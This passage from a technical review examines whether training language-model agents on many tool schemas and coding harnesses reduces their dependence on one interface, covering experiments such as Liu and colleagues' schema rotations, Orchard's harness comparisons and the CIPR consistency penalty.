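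The effect of an extra call also depends on what the call involves. Models that could handle the additional lookup in reference resolution scored at least as well as they did with native tools. In a separate experiment with Qwen3-4B, Liu and colleagues replaced one combined lookup with a chain of three, and success fell by 86 points.

Gemma-4-12B lost 79 points with flat merging and 3 with the union arrangement, while Qwen2.5-32B lost 1 with flat merging and 22 with the union arrangement. Each model did worse with a different arrangement, so the results can't be explained only by one arrangement being harder. Different training is a likely cause, although the experiment doesn't identify which part of the training is responsible.

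Training one model on several schemas at once separates the two most clearly. After this training, Qwen3-4B solved 81% of the tasks with native tools, 79% with merged tools and 62% with transactions. Merged tools had evidently been hard for the model mainly because they were unfamiliar. Its results with transactions also improved a great deal, but stayed 19 points behind those with native tools.

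A developer choosing a schema can't learn much from a few isolated calls. Liu and colleagues ranked the schemas for each model by how well the model followed simple instructions, but the ranking had a correlation of only 0.57 with the full results (1 would be a perfect match). Running 100 of the actual tasks with each schema raised the correlation to 0.81.

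## Does training on many formats remove the dependence?

Most of the agents that performed worse with renamed tools or a new harness had been trained on a single interface. They may have depended on it only because their training included no others. If so, developers could prevent lock-in by training agents on many tool names, schemas and harnesses.

### Why variety should help

The loss that SFT minimises gives a reason to expect this. If every recorded run uses `old_str`, a model can predict the name perfectly from habit. If the runs instead use four names equally often, and each run's schema declares the one in use, a model that relies on habit can give the right name a probability of only 1/4. That adds −log(1/4), or about 1.39, to the loss every time the name occurs. Copying the name from the schema adds almost nothing, so training favours reading the schema.

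By the same reasoning, if all four schemas use flat arguments, the model could still fail on a nested schema, because training never penalises the habit of writing flat ones.

Some developers already mix harnesses in training. According to *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026), the training data for the Laguna coding models includes runs from OpenHands, OpenCode and mini-swe-agent. Laguna's developers say the differences between these harnesses improved generalisation in internal evaluations, which outsiders can't check. They then run reinforcement learning only in the harness they ship to customers.

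*OpenForgeRL* (2026) provides figures. Its researchers trained two copies of Qwen3-30B-A3B on the same assistant tasks with the same recipe, one copy in a light harness called ZeroClaw and the other in ZeroClaw, OpenClaw and Codex. These are the scores on the ClawEval benchmark:

| Harnesses used in training | ZeroClaw | OpenClaw | Codex |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 32.5% | 11.4% | 12.2% |
| ZeroClaw | 46.0% | 14.7% | 16.8% |
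| All three | 48.5% | 20.9% | 32.5% |

Training in all three harnesses nearly doubled the Codex score compared with training in ZeroClaw alone. It also slightly raised the ZeroClaw score.

But the last row shows only that training in a harness helps in that harness. The ZeroClaw copy was the only one tested in harnesses it hadn't trained in. Its score was 29% higher than the untrained score in OpenClaw and 38% higher in Codex, compared with 42% in ZeroClaw, so by this measure most of the benefit of training in one harness carried over. The low scores in OpenClaw and Codex are partly due to the harnesses, since neither easily accepts custom tools and the researchers had to describe the benchmark's tools in separate files.

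### One schema or seven

A better test would be to train one model on a single interface and a copy on several, then try both on interfaces that neither has seen. Liu and colleagues came close to this with their simulated devices and apps. They trained Qwen3-4B on 2,000 requests from eight of the twelve domains, using either the native schema only or a rotation of seven schemas that included it. They did this once with SFT, on correct call sequences generated by a program, and once with RL.

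The table gives the untrained model's success rate and the change in points after each kind of training. Class dispatch is a schema that sorts all 168 operations into 12 merged tools.

| Schema | Untrained | SFT, native only | SFT, seven schemas | RL, native only | RL, seven schemas |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Native | 77% | +2 | −8 | +5 | +4 |
| Fully merged | 36% | +11 | +34 | +11 | +43 |
| Class dispatch | 66% | −26 | 0 | +5 | +5 |
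| Transaction | 28% | −10 | +23 | +2 | +34 |
| Reference resolution | 77% | −13 | −4 | +6 | +11 |
| Schema discovery | 7% | −5 | +67 | +6 | +68 |

RL on seven schemas is clearly the best of the four. It nearly eliminated the problem with merged tools and raised schema discovery from 7% to 75%, without lowering the score on any schema. The merged-tool and schema-discovery schemas were both in the training mixture.

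SFT on the native schema raised the score on that schema by 2 points but lowered scores on others by up to 26. SFT on seven schemas restored performance on the hard schemas but lowered the native score by an average of 8 points. The native score varied widely between runs, from 42% to 84% across four runs that differed only in their random seed.

Some of the harm from SFT may come from a lack of variety in how users' requests are worded, rather than from the schemas. The requests in the training data came from templates, and Liu and colleagues also rewrote them in everyday language while keeping the same calls. With 500 training examples, the average score over ten schemas was 68.0% with the everyday requests and 44.7% with the templated ones. Even 4,000 templated examples reached only 60.7%.

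### Does reinforcement learning narrow a model?

Ronacher suspects that RL in Anthropic's own harness made newer Claude models worse at other schemas. In the experiment by Liu and colleagues, however, RL on the native schema alone did not lower the score on any of the twelve schemas they tested. RL with one interface therefore doesn't necessarily make a model worse at using others.

A likely reason is that RL reinforces calls the model already writes, whereas SFT pushes it towards calls from another source. But native-only RL hardly helped with the hardest schemas either, adding 2 points on transactions and 6 on schema discovery.

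RL on a single schema can still reduce performance if that schema is unusual. When Liu and colleagues trained only on transactions, reference resolution fell from 77% to an average of 63% across two runs. Their training was also tiny by commercial standards, with a small model and 100 rounds of attempts. A company that runs RL for far longer in one harness could change its model much more.

The training environment was strict as well, which makes it a poor imitation of the forgiving harness that Ronacher describes. It rejected invalid calls, and the reward included a penalty for breaking a schema's protocol. Liu and colleagues relaxed these rules in further runs on transactions, then tested the models on schema discovery, which they hadn't practised and which the untrained model managed only 7% of the time:

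| Treatment of invalid calls in training | Transactions | Schema discovery |
|---|---|---|
| Rejected with an explanation | 74% | 49% |
| Rejected without an explanation | 75% | 49% |
| Carried out anyway | 76% | 8% |
| Rejected, but reward only for exact success | 72% | 11% |

The two models that faced both rejections and penalties became much better at following an unfamiliar protocol, but the model trained in a forgiving environment didn't. Scores on the practised schema didn't show this difference, because all four models learned transactions about equally well. The last row fits the earlier arithmetic, in which a model learns little from a rejected call that doesn't reduce its reward.

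This supports half of Ronacher's hypothesis. A forgiving environment removed a chance to learn to respect new schemas, but it didn't make the model worse at schema discovery than it was before training. Each row is a single run, and the benefit of full rejections isn't reliable. With a slightly different training setting, two runs with full rejections averaged only 20% on schema discovery.

That setting is the KL penalty, which many RL recipes use to keep a model's output probabilities close to those of the starting model. The penalty can preserve bad habits as well as existing skills. With an earlier mixture of six schemas, RL raised schema discovery to 75% without the penalty but to only 25% with a small one. When Liu and colleagues ran SFT on the mixture before RL, schema discovery reached 75% even with the penalty, because SFT had already changed the model.

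They conclude that RL fixes a model's poor performance on a hard schema only if that schema is in the training data, the model is free to move far from its starting point, and the environment rejects invalid calls. A company that wants its model to handle a customer's unusual tools can arrange the last two conditions in advance, but it can't include schemas it doesn't know about.

### New combinations and new kinds of change

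Variety would be a cure if practice with some schemas prepared a model for others. To test this, Liu and colleagues trained another copy of Qwen3-4B by SFT on seven changes to the native schema and tested it on changes it hadn't seen:

| Test schemas | Change in success |
|---|---|
| Changes used in training | +14.6 |
| New combinations of those changes | +8.8 |
| A stronger version of one of them | +11.2 |
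| New kinds of rewriting | −2.4 |
| New arrangements of whole classes of tools | +1.2 |

One new combination was a transaction that also required looking up a handle. The stronger version split a numeric argument into five ranges instead of the two in the training schema. The model evidently learned something more general than seven fixed layouts, since it could combine and extend what it was trained on.

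The gains did not extend to new kinds of change, even though some of these resembled changes the model had trained on. For example, the model had practised calling one tool that merged all the operations, but the group on which it lost 2.4 points included schemas that merged operations into several tools. Part of the explanation may be that Qwen3-4B already did well on some of these schemas before training, which left little room to improve. That doesn't apply to schema discovery, which belongs to the last group and started at 7%.

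Liu and colleagues ran this test only with SFT. RL may generalise better, but the main experiment shows little sign of this. Performance on interval split, which divides a tool by ranges of a number and wasn't in the RL mixture, improved by 5 points whether the model had trained on seven schemas or only on the native one.

The gains were also smaller on other benchmarks. Liu and colleagues took the model trained with RL on seven schemas and tested it on four existing tool-use benchmarks with rewritten tools. It improved by an average of 3 points on the schemas from its training and 0.3 points on the rest. Gains were larger for merged tools in two settings, at 21 points in retail customer service and 12 in office automation. After training, the model wrote at least 97% of isolated test calls correctly on each benchmark, but most of its task scores barely changed, so checking only whether calls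 were valid would have overestimated what training had achieved.

### Two coding harnesses and a third

For coding agents, Peng, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Orchard*, ran the experiment that Cheng and colleagues left half finished, with harnesses in place of edit formats. They fine-tuned two copies of Qwen3-30B-A3B on about 12,000 successful runs each. The runs came from the same teacher model and the same source of tasks, but one set used mini-swe-agent and the other OpenHands. Each copy then attempted SWE-bench Verified in both harnesses:

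| Training harness | Tested in mini-swe-agent | Tested in OpenHands |
|---|---|---|
| mini-swe-agent | 57.9% | 19.0% |
| OpenHands | 28.0% | 53.5% |

Within each column, the model trained in the harness being tested scored higher than the one trained in the other harness, by 30 points in mini-swe-agent and 34 in OpenHands. The two harnesses were about equally hard for models trained in them, so difficulty can't explain these gaps. The untrained model scored 22.0% in OpenHands, so training on 12,000 runs in mini-swe-agent did not improve its ability to repair code there.

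This is a much bigger loss than Thangarajah and colleagues found, where trained models kept more than half of their gains after a move. Peng and colleagues attribute the loss to the format of the calls, the layout of the results and habits about how a turn should go, but they didn't separate these causes. They also didn't train a third copy on 6,000 runs from each harness, which would have tested the effect of variety directly.

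Their full model comes closest to this missing test. They trained it on 107,185 runs, of which only 12,213 (11%) came from OpenHands. It scored 64.3% in mini-swe-agent and 62.1% in OpenHands, so the gap between the harnesses almost disappeared.

Training on about 12,000 OpenHands runs alone had produced a score of 53.5% in OpenHands. Adding some 95,000 runs from mini-swe-agent raised this by nearly 9 points, even though training on mini-swe-agent runs without any from OpenHands had been useless there. The added runs covered more tasks and included a second teacher, but they all used mini-swe-agent. The model apparently learned a good deal from them about repairing code, which it could apply in OpenHands once it also knew how to work there. A modest amount of practice in each harness may therefore be enough, with the rest of the training in whichever is cheapest to run.

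#### Kimi-CLI

Peng and colleagues also tested their model in Kimi-CLI, a harness absent from its training data, and compared it with two other open coding models:

| Model | OpenHands | mini-swe-agent | Kimi-CLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scale-SWE | 64.0% | Malformed calls | Malformed calls |
| OpenSWE-32B | 62.4% | 54.9% | 3.6% |
| Orchard | 62.1% | 64.3% | 45.0% |

Scale-SWE produced invalid output in every harness except its own, so it has no meaningful score in the others. OpenSWE-32B worked in mini-swe-agent but solved almost no tasks in Kimi-CLI. Orchard did far better but still lost 19 points, 30% of its best score. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, also in Kimi-CLI, Orchard solved 20.1% of the tasks and OpenSWE-32B solved none.

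Peng and colleagues conclude that training in a single harness can't produce an agent that works well across harnesses. Their comparison isn't controlled well enough to support that conclusion. Orchard also had more teachers and sources of tasks than the other two, and the models were trained from different starting models. OpenSWE-32B was trained from an older Qwen model that had received no post-training, so it may have had little earlier training with other tools. Scale-SWE's malformed calls might have a simple cause, as SWE-Lego's did in OpenCode, where the parser couldn't read the model's notation.

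OpenSWE-32B's result in mini-swe-agent even points the other way, since the model kept 88% of its score in an unfamiliar harness. The paper is inconsistent about which harness produced the model's 62.4% score, listing OpenHands in one place and SWE-agent in another. If it was SWE-agent, the switch was easier, because mini-swe-agent is a lighter version of it.

The proper control for the Kimi-CLI comparison would be a model trained on 107,000 runs from mini-swe-agent alone. Without it, we can't tell how much of Orchard's 45.0% comes from training on two harnesses and how much from the large number of repairs in the training data. Peng and colleagues later applied RL in mini-swe-agent only, which raised the score there to 67.5%, but the Kimi-CLI comparison appears to use the model from before RL.

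### Reinforcement learning in several harnesses

An experiment with RL was less encouraging. In *Multi-Harness Reinforcement Learning for Coding Agents*, Le, Cheng and colleagues (2026) took a copy of Qwen3-8B that had already gone through SFT and trained it on recorded attempts from Aider, OpenHands, Qwen Code and SWE-agent. Across these four harnesses, one version of their method improved the score by 0.48 points and the other by 0.77. In a minimal harness that the model hadn't seen, the changes were −0.03 and +0.13, which are indistinguishable from zero. Scores differed far more between harnesses, averaging 9.3% in OpenHands and 2.1% in Aider.

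The two versions differ in which attempts they compare. Suppose a model passes a task on all four attempts in one harness and fails it on all four in another. If training compares attempts only within a harness, each attempt's reward equals its group's average, so all eight have an advantage of zero and the model learns nothing from the task. If training pools all eight, the average reward is 0.5, so training reinforces everything the model did in the first harness, including how it wrote its calls, and discourages everything it did in the second.

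Pooling might therefore teach a model to act as if it were always in the easier harness. Le and colleagues found no consistent sign of this in the unseen harness, where pooling did 0.16 points better on average, well within the margin of error.

These results are only weak evidence against variety. The model solved about 6% of the problems, so it had little skill to transfer, and its RL data covered just 183 tasks. No copy was trained by RL in a single harness, so the experiment can't show whether four harnesses were better than one.

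How training combines harnesses may also matter. *Harness-S* (2026) describes a method that uses several related harnesses to draw out abilities, then trains the model to keep those abilities in its original harness. A small Qwen model trained this way did better in Claude Code and OpenClaw than a copy trained by RL on a fixed mixture of harnesses. It still did worse there than in its original harness, although differences between the harnesses themselves may explain some of that gap.

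### Hiding the names

Training can also change the tool and argument names every time, so that the model has no fixed names to memorise. Function masking, which Lin and colleagues described in 2025, replaces these names with random strings during training, so the model has to use the descriptions instead. Interface randomisation also varies the order of the tools, their descriptions and the wording of requests.

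Tajdini and colleagues argue that neither goes far enough, because training still scores the model on each interface separately. The model can succeed on every version it sees while using a shortcut that fails on the next one. In one of their ablations, they trained a small model with one extra, nearly identical tool added to each list. In tests where a request asked for the cheaper or faster of two equivalent tools, the model chose correctly 70.8% of the time when the right tool came first and 16.5% when it came second. Training had removed the names as a clue, and the model had learned to rely on position.

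Their remedy, Cross-Interface Policy Regularization (CIPR), compares the model's choices under two interfaces and penalises any difference. It first gives every tool and argument a neutral name, so `forecast(city, date)` becomes `function_01(arg_01, arg_02)`, but leaves the descriptions unchanged. Unlike function masking, CIPR also renames them after training. A small program replaces the names before the tools reach the model and translates the model's calls back to the original names.

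CIPR then builds a second interface from the first. It adds a worse copy of each tool, such as one described as deprecated or slower, or one that lacks an argument the task needs. It also renumbers and reorders all the tools, so the forecast tool might become `function_42` and its deprecated copy `function_73`. Because a program makes these changes, the correspondence between tools in the two lists is known.

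#### Two penalties for inconsistent choices

The comparison uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far one set of probabilities is from another:

D = Σ p log(p/q).

Here p is the probability of a choice under the changed interface, q is the probability of the same choice under the neutral one, and the sum runs over all the tools plus the option of calling none. If the two sets of probabilities are identical, D is zero. The KL penalty in ordinary RL instead compares a model with an earlier version of the same model.

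Suppose a user asks for tomorrow's weather and the model makes these choices (the numbers are invented):

| Choice | Neutral interface | Same tools, new numbers |
|---|---|---|
| Forecast tool | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Past-weather tool | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| No call | 0.1 | 0.1 |

The divergence is 0.5 × log(0.5/0.8) + 0.4 × log(0.4/0.1) + 0, or about 0.32. If training raises the forecast tool to 0.78 under the new numbers and lowers the past-weather tool to 0.12, the divergence falls to about 0.002. Training holds the neutral probabilities fixed as the target, so the penalty can't move them towards the worse choices.

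CIPR applies this formula in two ways. For the first penalty, called rescoring, it takes one of the model's responses, replaces its tool numbers with the new ones, and compares the probabilities at each point where the model chose a tool. This takes little compute because the model doesn't have to generate any new text.

Rescoring would be unfair if the interface also gained tools, since the model should reason about them. The second penalty, called rollout, therefore has the model write several new responses under each interface, and CIPR compares the average probabilities. A twin doesn't exist in the neutral interface, so its probability there is zero, which CIPR replaces with a tiny floor value to keep the formula finite. If the model moved 0.1 of its probability from the forecast tool to the deprecated twin, the divergence would be about 2.4 with a floor of 10⁻¹². The penalty for favoring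 a deprecated twin is therefore much larger than the penalty for the mix-up in the table.

#### What the comparison adds

Tajdini and colleagues report that interface changes not seen in training cut a trained agent's accuracy by nearly 25%, and that CIPR recovers 10.5% without lowering accuracy on the original interface. The detailed result closest to these figures is for Qwen3.5-4B on tests that add a cheaper or faster equivalent of the right tool. After ordinary RL training, the model scored 84.8% with the original tools and 60.2% after the change. With CIPR, it scored 73.0% after the change.

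This loss is less alarming than it sounds, because nearly all of the model's wrong choices were calls to an equivalent tool that would have done the job. In these tests, that tool has the familiar name but is slower or more expensive, and the user expresses no preference. Typing errors in the request lowered the same model's accuracy by 4.6 points, and misleading extra tools lowered it by less than one point.

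The results also make it possible to separate the parts of the method. These are average accuracies over three groups of held-out changes:

| Training and tool names | Qwen2.5-3B | Qwen3.5-4B |
|---|---|---|
| One interface, original names | 40.6% | 76.4% |
| One interface, neutral names in the test | 49.5% | 73.4% |
| Varied interfaces, neutral names | 54.2% | 79.7% |
| CIPR | 56.1% | 80.7% |

With neutral names in use, training on varied interfaces added 5 to 6 points, and the consistency penalties added another 1 or 2. Most of the gain from training therefore came from the varied interfaces alone. The extra gain from CIPR could be partly luck, since each version had only one training run.

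The held-out changes weren't entirely new, either. Some twins in training were copies marked as slower, and calling one counted as a mistake. Half of the tests on equivalent tools also involve a stated delay. Compared with its one-interface version under neutral names, when the request expressed no preference, Qwen2.5-3B improved by 15 points on the plainest delay test but by only 4 on the matching price test. Qwen3.5-4B improved about equally on both, so the larger model may have learned a lesson that applies beyond delay.

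CIPR also mostly hides the model's preference for familiar names rather than removing it. When Tajdini and colleagues tested the smaller CIPR model on requests for the cheaper or faster tool, with the tools in their original order, it scored 60.5% with neutral names and 28.7% with the original ones. Ordinary RL training gave almost the same scores, 59.7% and 29.6%.

#### The online shop again

CIPR repaired the same kind of agent whose shopping scores collapsed when Gu and colleagues renamed two actions. Renaming `search` and `click` to `find` and `press` cut AgentLM-7B's score from 78.9 to 5.5. Tajdini and colleagues trained a copy to match the original agent's choices under neutral names, using only the rescoring penalty. The copy scored 81.0 with neutral names and 76.0 with `find` and `press`. Both the copy and the original agent scored zero when the two actions' names were swapped.

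The original agent scored 75.7 with neutral names before any of this training. This is surprising because Gu and colleagues had found that meaningless symbols harmed the AgentLM models as severely as synonyms did. The two teams may have introduced the new names differently in the prompt, in which case the collapse depends on more than the names.

#### Longer tasks and code edits

Most of the evidence for CIPR comes from single requests, and its advantage disappears in longer conversations. In simulated customer service for a shop, Qwen3.5-4B scored 66.7 after ordinary RL and 57.3 after CIPR. With changed tools, it scored between 63 and 66 after ordinary RL and between 54 and 59 after CIPR. CIPR had the smaller gap between original and changed tools, but ordinary RL scored higher in every condition. The test with the original tools used fewer than 100 conversations, so the size of the difference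 is uncertain.

The largest model in the experiments has 9 billion parameters. The penalties cover only which tool the model calls, not the arguments, which contain the code in a call to an editing tool. For the missing colon in `primes.py`, a program could easily confirm that a string replacement and a V4A patch produce the same file. But a model chooses an edit from a practically endless set of possible texts, so CIPR can't compare the probabilities of a short list of options. Tajdini and colleagues cite program edits as a case where equivalent actions are harder to construct.
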